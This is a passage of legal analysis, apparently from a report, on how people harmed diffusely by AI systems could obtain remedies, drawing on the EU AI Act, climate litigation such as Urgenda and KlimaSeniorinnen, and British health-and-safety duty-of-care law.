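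The *TransUnion* class asked only for money, not for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Kavanaugh noted that a person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm may be able to seek an injunction to prevent it, even though the risk alone would not support a claim for damages. For AI systems that have not yet harmed anyone, a right to an injunction would be more useful than a right to compensation, if somebody can show that the danger is imminent enough.

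Zakharov's case had the widest formal effect. Because he challenged the system as a whole, the court examined all of Russia's rules on intercepting phone calls and found them incompatible with the right to privacy. It awarded him legal costs but no compensation for distress. Russia did not fix the problem, and in 2024 the court ruled against it again in *Podchasov v. Russia*, over the authorities' access to people's stored internet communications.

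### Complaining under the AI Act

Instead of going to court, Elena could complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that polices products on the market. Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to do this, even if they are not a victim. For example, a retired engineer who has never applied for a loan could complain that a bank's published documentation is missing a required test.

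Article 85 is much weaker on what happens after a complaint is filed. The authority must take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The article does not oblige it to investigate, give the complainant a decision or pay them anything. According to a recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights an AI system has damaged. That may be true of Elena, but it does not help people whom existing law does not recognise as victims.

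The Commission's AI Office handles some of these complaints itself, mainly about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must identify themselves, receive a reference number, and are told if the complaint falls outside the office's remit. When a national authority refers a case, the 2026 amendment gives the AI Office four months to tell the authority whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. Article 85 could easily be improved by giving ordinary complainants the same reasoned answer. The office can open an investigation after a complaint, but any fines it collects go into the EU budget.

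Different complaint rules apply to general-purpose models, which underlie products such as chatbots. Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties of the companies that provide these models, including assessing and reducing systemic risks for the most advanced ones. The public complaints tool excludes all three articles. Only a "downstream provider", a company that builds an AI system on such a model, has a formal right to complain about these models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) further limits this right to models that the provider has placed on the EU market.

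This seems backwards. Anyone can use Article 85 to complain about breaches of rules that mostly protect identifiable people, such as loan and job applicants, but only businesses can use the channel for rules on danger to society as a whole. Businesses may also hesitate to use it, because a start-up that complains about its supplier has to give its name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the supplier can read the file when it defends itself. Citizens can still write to the AI Office, but the Act does not require it to treat their letters as complaints.

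### Groups that exist only in a model

Suppose the bank's software made the same mistake about 40,000 other people. Combining their claims ought to help, but they are not an organised group. A post on the blog Transformative Private Law distinguishes organised groups, such as associations and minorities, from *inferred groups* that a model creates to classify people, such as "likely defaulters" or "persuadable" users. The members of an inferred group do not know one another and may not know that the group exists. Its membership can also change each time the model runs.

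People cannot easily avoid ending up in such a group. Cofone, in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, explains that a platform can make good guesses even about someone who has never used it, because it knows a lot about similar people who have.

Three EU laws might help the 40,000, and each has a gap:

- Under the GDPR, a non-profit organisation can claim compensation for people only if each of them has authorised it to do so. People who do not know that a model has classified them are unlikely to authorise anyone.
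- The Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, and since July 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. The directive does not cover workers scored by their employer, students ranked by a university or welfare claimants flagged for fraud, because none of them is acting as a consumer.
- The AI Act refers repeatedly to harm to "groups of persons" but does not give those groups a claim of their own.

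The gap is narrower for injunctions than for compensation. A consumer organisation can ask a court to stop an unlawful scoring practice without listing everyone it affects, and an order to stop protects the whole group. Compensation requires someone to work out who was in the group and what each person lost. EU law therefore gives Elena and the other bank customers a reasonable way to stop the practice but a poor way to get their money back. Employees in the same position cannot use the consumer route for either purpose.

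The blog post recommends that countries include people in group claims automatically unless they opt out, and that courts accept simpler evidence of support. In a Dutch case against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce, clicks on a "like" button on the campaign's website helped to show that people backed the claim. An opt-out system would cover people who never hear about the case, but the court would still need to know whom to pay. A duty to keep records might help more with this. Members of the group don't know they belong to it, but the bank had to attach the label "likely defaulter" to real applications in order to reject them. If the law made the bank keep those records, a court could reconstruct the list. This would not work when a company has used anonymised data and cannot trace its decisions back to people.

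### An internally deployed model at each gate

In this case, Ruth, a teacher with no connection to any AI company, takes Elena's place. A developer has skipped a safety test it promised to run on a model it uses only internally. Ruth would normally never find out, so to give her the best possible chance, we assume that an employee leaks a memo about the missing test to a newspaper and she reads it.

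| Gate | What Ruth can show | US federal court | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the harm | A leaked memo | Passes, but only because of the leak | Passes, but only because of the leak |
| Being personally affected | The same small risk as everyone else | **Fails.** She has no injury to claim damages for, and the danger is too uncertain for an injunction | **Fails.** She has no convincing evidence that the harm will probably reach her |
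| Proving cause | No accident, and perhaps some money spent on emergency supplies | **Fails.** Spending money on precautions does not create standing | **Fails.** Nothing links the government's inaction to a harm of her own |
| Remedy that changes the conduct | A request for an order to run the test | An order would work, but the court never gets that far | A ruling could press the state to regulate, but the court never gets that far |

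The remedy is the easiest part of Ruth's case, the reverse of Elena's situation. A court could reduce the danger for everybody by ordering one company to run one test. But Ruth can't get that order because she would have to show that the danger is to her in particular. Better transparency would make the leak unnecessary, but she would still be unable to meet this requirement.

She would not get much further with a claim for data protection damages. The developer may well have trained the model on something she once wrote online, and that might breach the GDPR. But the breach would concern how the company used her data and would not have caused the missing safety test, so any compensation would be for a different wrong.

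That leaves the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service in the EU, as well as those it sells there. If the developer runs the system in the EU, Ruth could try an Article 85 complaint, and she would not have to be a victim. But she would have to identify a rule about AI systems that the company had broken. The duty to assess systemic risk is one of the rules on models, which the public complaints tool excludes. The channel for those rules covers only models on the EU market and accepts complaints only from downstream providers. The Act's definition of a downstream provider includes a company that builds on its own model, so if only the developer uses the model, only the developer could qualify.

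## Extending rights through climate rulings, public-interest standing and duties on the state

Ruth's claim failed mainly because the danger to her was no greater than the danger to everyone else. People who sue over climate change have the same difficulty, but courts in the Netherlands and Strasbourg have found that governments violated human rights by doing too little about a threat to the whole population. These rulings are the best evidence that rights can cover harm with no identifiable victim. In both cases an organisation brought the successful claim, and it sued the state, not the polluters.

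### The duty to protect people from others

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments have *positive obligations*, which are duties to actively protect people's rights, including against private companies. A state can therefore violate the right to life without killing anyone, if officials knew or should have known of a serious danger and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

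In 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people. Two years earlier, experts had warned the authorities that nobody had taken precautions against such an explosion. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that Turkey had violated the right to life, which requires states to have rules for licensing and supervising dangerous activities, whoever carries them out.

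Suppose, similarly, that a regulator receives a test report showing that the AI software at a city's waterworks sometimes adds too much chlorine, and does nothing. If people are then poisoned, their families would have a good claim against the state, even though a private firm wrote the software. But Öneryıldız had already lost nine relatives when he sued. The state's duty exists before the accident, but individuals can rarely enforce it until afterwards.

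### The Urgenda case

The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental organisation, sued the Dutch state to make it cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. In 2015 a district court ordered faster cuts, mainly under Dutch tort law (the law of civil wrongs). The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018 but relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed.

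The state objected that Urgenda was not a victim under Article 34. The Supreme Court held that Article 34 only governs who may complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The Dutch civil code lets a foundation sue to protect interests that many people share, so Urgenda did not have to name a victim.

The court ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, and let the government decide how. The court based this figure on the conclusion of the UN's climate science panel that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by then, a range governments had repeatedly endorsed. Natural Justice (2020), an African legal organisation, stresses this scientific and international consensus in its summary of the case. The Dutch courts also did not accept the global nature of climate change as an excuse for the state, according to InforMEA,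 a United Nations legal database.

International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the judgment as implemented. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 percent below the 1990 level, although the pandemic and a mild winter helped.

### The KlimaSeniorinnen case

KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are especially likely to die in heatwaves. The association and four of its members argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Swiss courts dismissed the case without examining its substance. In April 2024 the Grand Chamber, the European Court of Human Rights' most senior formation, ruled for the association but refused to hear the four women's own complaints.

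The court created a test for individuals with a threshold it called "especially high". According to ClientEarth's *Victim or not*, applicants must face "a high intensity of exposure" to the effects of climate change, and there must be "a pressing need" to protect them individually because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The women had medical evidence that heat made them ill, but the court was not persuaded that ordinary precautions against heatwaves would fail to protect them.

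The association had an easier test and did not have to show that any member would qualify as a victim. It had to be lawfully established, exist to defend people against climate threats, and be genuinely able to represent them. Sefkow-Werner's *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* calls these criteria mostly formal and explains that the court wanted to protect rights effectively while still excluding cases brought purely on the public's behalf.

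Oddly, the court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, although none of the individuals before it counted as a victim. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* criticises the judgment for effectively excluding individuals. Letting an association bring the case still seems sensible for diffuse harms, because it can pay for experts and continue the case after its older members have died. It also spares the court thousands of nearly identical applications.

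Switzerland lost mainly because its laws had "critical gaps", as International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* explains. Switzerland had not set a carbon budget (the total amount a country may still emit) or an equivalent limit on its emissions, and it had missed earlier targets. The court also found that the Swiss courts had denied the association proper access to justice. It awarded 80,000 euros in costs but, unlike the Dutch courts, did not order a specific cut in emissions.

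### Switzerland's response

Both chambers of the Swiss parliament accused the Strasbourg court of judicial activism. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, checks whether countries obey the court. In autumn 2024 the Swiss government reported that its new climate laws already satisfied the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment. Heri (2025), in *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*, points out that these laws still contained no carbon budget. Switzerland replied that countries have never agreed on a method for calculating one.

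The committee rejected Switzerland's position in March 2025 and later invited it to consider an independent climate council. The government declined on 30 September 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2026). At its third review, on 4 December, the committee kept the case open. The association and Greenpeace report in Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026) that Switzerland must now explain how it will reach its 2030 target and how it will monitor its policy without a climate council. The committee did welcome an outside review of climate policy that Switzerland had commissioned, according to Ticinonews' *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026). It will return to the case by December 2027, according to intlawch's *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling* (2026).

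Italy has moved faster after a more specific ruling. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), about illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, the Strasbourg court gave Italy two years to draw up a strategy and set up independent monitoring and a public information platform. The Committee of Ministers had welcomed Italy's strategy by March 2026 (Council of Europe, *Implementing ECHR rulings*, 2026). Local pollution is an easier problem than climate change, so the more specific order probably explains only part of Italy's faster progress.

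*Cannavacciuolo* is less encouraging about who can sue. The court accepted residents of the polluted area as victims without proof that the waste had made them ill. But it refused to hear the environmental associations, because it had relaxed its standing rules for associations specifically for climate change cases. An organisation worried about AI would have to persuade the court to make a second exception.

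### The International Court of Justice's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, gave a unanimous advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The court advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this duty exists independently of the climate treaties they have signed. A state can breach it by failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

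The opinion addresses harms with no identifiable victim in two ways. First, states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so a country that has suffered no damage can still demand that another country stop a breach. Second, a state can be in breach even if nobody can trace a particular loss to its conduct. A country must prove a sufficiently direct and certain causal link only if it wants compensation.

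This is closer to what AI risks require than anything in the Strasbourg case law. A government might argue that a neighbouring state breaches a similar duty by letting a company run a dangerous model. But the argument would be new, and an advisory opinion does not bind anyone. Ruth could not bring the case herself, because only states can sue in this court.

### Procedural rights for the public

Environmental law also gives people rights over how public authorities make decisions. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU and most European countries have joined, contains three such rights. Smuha proposes copying them for AI.

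| Right | In environmental law | Smuha's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason | Anyone can ask about the AI systems an authority uses, including those it buys from companies |
| Participation | The public can comment on a proposed project, and the authority must consider the comments and explain its decision | The public can comment before an authority buys or builds an AI system that might damage a societal interest |
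| Access to justice | People can challenge decisions that breach the other two rights or environmental law | People can challenge decisions that breach the other two rights or AI law, without showing that they suffered harm |

These rights are one of three mechanisms that Smuha takes from environmental law. The other two are an independent monitoring agency and public oversight, which includes compulsory impact assessments. Suppose a city wants software to screen benefit applications. Before designing or buying it, the city would publish an assessment of the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and residents could point out omissions. Once the system was running, independent auditors would check it regularly and the city would publish at least their conclusions.

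The AI Act includes a weaker version of this. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess the effects of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. The Act does not require them to consult the public or to assess effects on democracy separately.

The Aarhus right to go to court is narrower than Smuha's description of it as open to all members of society. Countries may require claimants to show a sufficient interest or the impairment of a right, although environmental organisations that meet national requirements automatically have a sufficient interest. A drafter who wants organisations working on AI harms to have the same advantage should write it into the law.

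The EU's own courts have a stricter test for standing. Under this *Plaumann* test, people who challenge an EU decision not addressed to them must usually show that it affects them differently from everyone else. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* examines whether *KlimaSeniorinnen* could change this. A 2006 EU regulation partly avoids the problem by letting environmental organisations ask EU institutions to review some of their own decisions. A 2021 amendment allowed more people to request reviews, and of more kinds of decisions. The AI Act has no similar procedure for decisions of the AI Office, so an organisation challenging one in court would probably have to meet the *Plaumann* test.

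The rights Smuha proposes would work best in the case of the benefits office, and so would address part of the gradual loss of human control. They would do little about internal deployment, where a private company holds the information and there is no decision by a public authority to challenge. Smuha suggests exploring similar rights against private firms whose systems shape public life, such as social media platforms, while protecting legitimate business secrets. A licensing requirement would be another solution. If a developer needed a public permit to run its most powerful models internally, as a factory needs one to pollute a river, Ruth could ask to see the application, comment on it and perhaps challenge the permit.

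### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a framework convention on AI that aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign (Eunews, 2024), and the convention had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it in May 2026 but is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in entries up to 29 June 2026, records no other ratification.

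The convention treats democracy as something to protect in its own right. Article 5 requires governments to take measures aimed at preventing the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges. Governments must also have a system for assessing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties address societal harm much more directly than most human rights treaties do. But the article on remedies covers only human rights violations, so a citizen whose parliament gradually lost influence to AI systems would have no remedy under the convention unless someone had also violated a human right.

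Private developers have no direct duties under the convention. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed. The EU chose the first but declared that it would meet the obligations through the AI Act, so developers in Europe will probably have few new duties.

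The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that runs a model only internally might try to rely on this exclusion, though the argument would be weak if its staff already use the model for real work.

### How far the climate rulings carry over to AI

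Judges in the climate cases could rely on measurements. Scientists count emissions in tonnes, a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and models estimate the warming that follows. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* this let the court specify that governments should set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget or its equivalent, adopt interim targets, show whether they are meeting those targets, keep the targets up to date and act in good time.

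A similar checklist for the loss of human control would require governments to measure something, such as how often benefits officials overrule their software. But a fall from 10 percent to 1 percent could mean either that officials had stopped checking or that the software had improved. Smuha acknowledges that harms of this kind are harder to measure than an oil spill. The Swiss dispute over carbon budgets suggests that a reluctant government can find grounds to argue even when the measurements are good.

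Causation raises a similar problem. The Dutch courts could hold the Netherlands responsible for its share of climate change because emissions add up in a known way. Their reasoning would help rebut an agency's excuse that every other agency also relies on AI. But nobody knows how to calculate one agency's share of a general loss of control.

Other AI risks are easier to prove. Engineers can test how often the software at a waterworks fails, which makes AI in infrastructure more like the Istanbul rubbish tip than like climate change. Internal deployment falls in between, since tests can reveal a dangerous ability without showing how likely a disaster is. Laws requiring developers to report such results to the government would also strengthen later human rights claims, because officials could no longer claim ignorance.

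Supporters of these claims can respond to uncertainty by citing the precautionary approach, which the International Court of Justice endorsed. Under this approach, states should not postpone action against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is incomplete. This is a good argument against a government with no policy on dangerous AI, but it is much less useful against one with a weak policy, because a judge still has to decide how much protection is enough.

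Lawsuits of this kind are also slow. KlimaSeniorinnen first petitioned the Swiss government in 2016, and ten years later Switzerland is still arguing about what it has to do. If a case about an AI system took as long, the developer would probably have replaced the system several times before the court ruled.

### Whether every harm can be a rights violation

Some lawyers object that using rights this way leaves them with very little meaning. A right normally gives one person's claim priority over ordinary policy. But if a dangerous power station violates the neighbours' rights, closing it might violate the rights of hospital patients who need the electricity. An unelected judge would then have to weigh harms and benefits as a parliament does. Tim Eicke, the only one of the seventeen judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* to dissent on the climate duty, thought the majority had gone well beyond the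 permissible limits of interpretation.

Smuha accepts part of this objection, agreeing with the legal scholar Karen Yeung that AI can harm the social foundations of rights in ways that no particular right covers. But Smuha replies that most human rights already have a social side, because protecting them benefits society as a whole. The secret ballot, for example, protects both the voter and the election. A worker who would happily show her ballot to her employer must still vote in secret, because if some workers could prove how they had voted, the employer could pressure the others. Few people think this social side makes the right to vote meaningless.

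This reply seems right but incomplete, because the secret ballot also has definite content, and an official can check whether a polling station has booths. A right to human control over public institutions would be far vaguer. Before courts could enforce it in a benefits office, for example, a legislature would have to specify which decisions an official must make personally and what records would show that the official had really made them.

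## Writing a duty of care that covers the public at large

A legislature can protect people from a dangerous AI system without giving any of them a right, by ordering the developer to take care and sending inspectors to check. Courts already enforce a duty of care through negligence law, but normally only for people who have been injured. In 1974 the British Parliament removed the injury requirement for dangers that employers create. Drafters of laws on social media and AI have since tried similar approaches, with mixed results.

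### What a negligence claim requires

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to calculate drug doses. The developer skipped its usual test of children's doses, and the software gives a boy called Sam ten times too much of a drug. To win damages, Sam's family has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The developer owed Sam a duty to avoid this kind of injury.
- **Breach.** It took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
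- **Cause.** The missing test would have revealed the error. If a doctor misread the screen and would have given the overdose anyway, the claim fails.
- **Damage.** Sam suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises, and the developer could have foreseen it.

If a nurse notices the mistake and Sam never receives the drug, his family has no claim, however careless the developer was. As Lord Macmillan put it in *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case behind modern British negligence law, "The law takes no cognizance of carelessness in the abstract". Steele (2007) explains in *Breach of Duty Causing Harm?* that the purpose of negligence law is to decide who should bear the cost of accidents, so without an accident there is no cost to shift.

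Steele contrasts this with the view of another legal scholar, Nicholas McBride, that a duty of care obliges people to be careful, not just to pay compensation afterwards. On that view, a court could order someone to stop being negligent before anyone got hurt. That would help with AI risks, but the British courts have shown little sign of going so far.

*Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co Ltd* (2007) shows how strict the damage requirement is. Employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed pleural plaques, patches of scarring around the lungs that usually cause no symptoms. The workers also faced a risk of fatal disease, and one had become mentally ill from worrying about it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the plaques, the risk and the worry did not amount to damage, individually or together.

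These workers had far better evidence than Ruth, the teacher who read about a skipped AI safety test, because they knew who had endangered them and the asbestos had left marks in their bodies. The Scottish Parliament later passed a law that let people with pleural plaques sue, so a legislature can widen the definition of damage. But even that law requires a claimant with plaques, and most AI risks leave no such trace.

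### How Britain dropped the injured claimant

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people who do not work for it to "risks to their health or safety". An employer can breach this duty by exposing people to a risk, whereas a claim in negligence requires damage.

The Science Museum in London tested what that word meant. According to *HC Deb 08 November 1989 vol 159 c636W* (1989) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the authorities charged the museum after inspecting its water cooling plant. The cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, a dangerous form of pneumonia caught by breathing in contaminated droplets. Nobody had fallen ill, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public.

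In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Lord Justice Steyn said that the ordinary meaning of "risk" includes a possibility of danger, and that the museum's narrower reading would make a central part of the Act much harder to enforce. The prosecution therefore did not have to show that anyone had fallen ill, or even that bacteria had reached the street.

The House of Lords made prosecutions easier still in *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), which concerned a man who died when his dumper truck overturned. Once the prosecution proves that work created a risk of injury, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The prosecution does not have to identify which precaution the employer missed, but it must give fair notice of its case (LCCSA case summary, 2008).

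This reversal of the burden of proof would be especially useful for AI, because the developer has the test results and the engineers. It is also harsh, since a company can be guilty of a crime without anyone identifying its mistake. A drafter who finds that too severe could keep the reversed burden for orders and civil penalties, but require the prosecution to prove its full case for a criminal conviction.

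The courts have set some limits on section 3. In 2008 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster after a three-year-old jumped from some playground steps, hit his head and later died. Section 3 covers real risks, and the judges did not think it covered the everyday risks of childhood. Because section 3 is "very broad", the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also has a policy on when inspectors should use it.

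HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* gives three conditions for section 3 to apply. There must be an employer or self-employed person, a risk to the health or safety of someone who does not work for them, and a link between that risk and the way they run their business. None of these conditions excludes software. A British developer whose model exposed the public to physical danger could therefore already be in breach, even if it never released the model.

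Proving it would be harder than in the museum's case. An inspector can find bacteria known to be deadly in a water sample. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a test showing that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, together with evidence that the model is easy to steal. If the developer has not run the test, the inspector may have no evidence to present in court.

### From workplaces to social media

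*Online harm reduction*, a report by Woods and Perrin (2019) for the Carnegie UK Trust, proposed a similar duty for social media companies. Lorna Woods is a professor of internet law, and William Perrin is a former civil servant who helped create Ofcom, the British communications regulator. They compared a social network to an office, bar or theme park, whose owner cannot control everything visitors do but designs the place and can make it safer.

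Their first idea was to protect only users. They widened it because of cases such as that of a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a site she has never joined. They considered copying Britain's waste law, which requires companies to handle waste carefully without specifying who they owe that duty to, but thought this too broad for a law that affects speech. Instead they adapted section 3 to cover anyone the service might affect.

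Section 3 forbids employers to expose outsiders to risks, but the Woods and Perrin draft changed the wording and would have required companies to ensure that outsiders "are not appreciably harmed". Woods and Perrin clearly wanted Ofcom to act early, but a company could argue that it had not broken such a duty until somebody suffered harm. An AI law should therefore use Section 3's wording.

Woods and Perrin wanted the regulator, Ofcom, to look at whole systems, and they wanted approved organisations to bring "super-complaints" about widespread problems. They did not want individuals to sue or complain to Ofcom about a breach. They also included harm to democracy and the justice system in the duty of care, citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between private harms, such as bullying, and public harms that damage a culture or a democracy.

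Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019) reports that the government accepted the central idea in April 2019. The trust then published its *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, which it presented as a short and simple way to legislate. The Online Safety Act 2023 has more than 200 sections and imposes many specific duties instead of a single general duty. Companies must assess the risk that their service will spread illegal content, take proportionate measures against it, and give children extra protection.

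The Act omits two of the broader ideas. The government dropped a proposed duty concerning content that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics warned that companies would remove lawful speech. The Act also defines harm as physical or psychological, which leaves out damage to democracy as such. It does include the super-complaints, so Parliament was willing to enforce a duty without an injured claimant, but much less willing to protect society's interests separately from those of individuals.

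Ofcom has mostly enforced the parts of the Act that are easy to check. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's record of Ofcom's work, describes a £700,000 fine in September 2026 for a pornography site without effective age checks. In October, Ofcom opened investigations into two other sites, partly over whether they had carried out proper risk assessments. Ofcom does not have to identify a child or adult harmed by the site in either situation. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* notes that exposing children to a risk of harmful content may itself justify a higher fine.

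Ofcom often avoids formal cases because, as its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* explains, informal pressure can fix a problem sooner. For example, Reed Smith reports that in April 2026 Ofcom raised concerns about child abuse images on the file-sharing service Transfer.it. The service's owner redid the risk assessment and began checking files against known abuse images, so Ofcom had closed the matter by September without an investigation.

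It is less clear that children are safer. In October 2026 Ofcom reported that most children still said they had seen harmful content within a four-week period, with no significant change in the nine months after the child safety duties began. Nine months is a short time, and changes in children's habits could hide improvements by companies. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge an AI law by the number of assessments that companies complete.

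### Reasonable care in American AI laws

California came close to passing a similar duty for AI in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down, outside audits and an assessment of its dangers before release. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

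Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general could sue without an injured claimant. But the penalties applied only if a model had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The British court had required only a possibility of danger. A developer that skipped a test could have argued that the danger was uncertain and distant, which is roughly how Ruth lost her case in federal court.

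Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the part of his message that the committee quotes, he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, but he did not object to the idea of reasonable care. A small model advising doctors could be more dangerous than a large one writing advertisements, and Newsom worried that the law would give the public a false sense of security. This is a fair objection to the bill's scope but a weaker one to the duty itself, since a reasonable developer would take more care with a model that advises doctors.

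The law that California passed the following year, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has no general duty of this kind. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature observes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why a legislature acted and are not binding. The bill's duties mostly require large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. A lawyer might still cite the finding in a negligence case to show what the state expects of developers, but only on behalf of a client who had already suffered damage.

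Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care in 2024. It covered developers of high-risk AI systems and the companies that used them, but it only required them to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, such as unfair rejections for jobs or loans. Only the attorney general could enforce it. The duty would have helped people like Derek Mobley, the rejected job applicant, but not people living near an unsafe power station. The state postponed the law and in 2026 replaced it with one that relies more on notices and explanations, so the courts never got to decide what reasonable care meant.

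Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let injured people, as well as state and federal attorneys general, sue developers that fail to take reasonable care in designing their systems. The bill is based on product liability, the law on defective goods, so it mainly addresses harm that a product has already caused. It will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

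### A duty to the public without a number

A Dutch case against Shell shows what can happen when a court accepts a duty to the public that no legislature has defined. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental organisation, and several other groups sued the oil company in 2019. They relied on an unwritten duty of care under the Dutch civil code, which requires people and companies to act with proper care towards others.

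In 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's petrol and gas, although Shell had more freedom over how to reduce those. The 45 percent figure came from scientific reports on how far the whole world needed to cut emissions.

The Court of Appeal cancelled the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell owed people a duty to help prevent dangerous climate change, and that human rights helped to define that duty. But it could not find enough scientific agreement on how much one oil company should cut its emissions. The world might burn more gas for a while as it burns less coal, so a global average is not a suitable target for an oil and gas company. The court also thought that other companies could sell more fuel if Shell sold less. Shell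 was already planning a large enough cut in emissions from its own operations. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

*Shell* differs in this way from *Urgenda*, in which the Dutch courts could rely on a range that scientists had calculated for developed countries. A duty of care for AI could still work even though nobody knows what level of risk one developer may create, because a court does not always need a number. Ruth wanted the developer to run a particular test, and a judge can order that without calculating the developer's share of all AI risk. Courts are therefore more likely to uphold a duty to take specific precautions than a duty to reduce danger by a certain percentage.

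### Drafting the duty

Adapted for AI, section 3 might look like this:

> Every developer of a frontier model must conduct its business, including its own use of the model, so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose anyone else to risks to their health or safety.

Anyone drafting a duty of care to the public has to decide whom it protects, what kinds of harm it covers, and whether creating a risk of harm is enough to breach it. Existing laws differ on these points.

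| Law | Whom it protects | Is a risk enough? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The person making the claim | No, there must be damage | The injured person |
| 1974 Act, section 3 | Anyone outside the workforce whom the business may affect | Yes | Inspectors |
| Online Safety Act | Mainly users, especially children | Yes, for example if a site has no age checks | Ofcom |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The public | For penalties, only if the risk is imminent | Attorney general |
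| Colorado's 2024 law (replaced) | Consumers facing discrimination | Yes | Attorney general |
| *Shell* appeal ruling | People threatened by climate change | Yes, but the court would not set a figure | Organisations acting in the public interest |

"Anyone else" is broad enough to include Ruth, and she does not have to prove that the danger is greater for her than for her neighbours. "Health or safety" is much narrower. It covers the threat from a model that helps to spread a virus, but it may not cover the harm done when officials stop checking a model's recommendations. Adding "or to democratic institutions" would nominally cover that harm, but the phrase would be as vague as a right to human control over institutions, so the harm probably needs separate duties.

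The word "risks" also needs some limit, because almost any software could contribute to an accident. A drafter could write "material risks", as long as the statute makes clear that a small chance of a very large disaster is material. Otherwise, a developer might claim that a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people is too remote to matter.

### Deciding what is reasonable when the technology is new

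"Reasonably practicable" is a demanding standard. Woods and Perrin explain that a company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a court valued each life at 5 million euros, the AI system with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people would carry an expected loss of 50 million euros a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for 60 million would cost more than it saved, but not grossly more, so the developer would probably have to pay for it.

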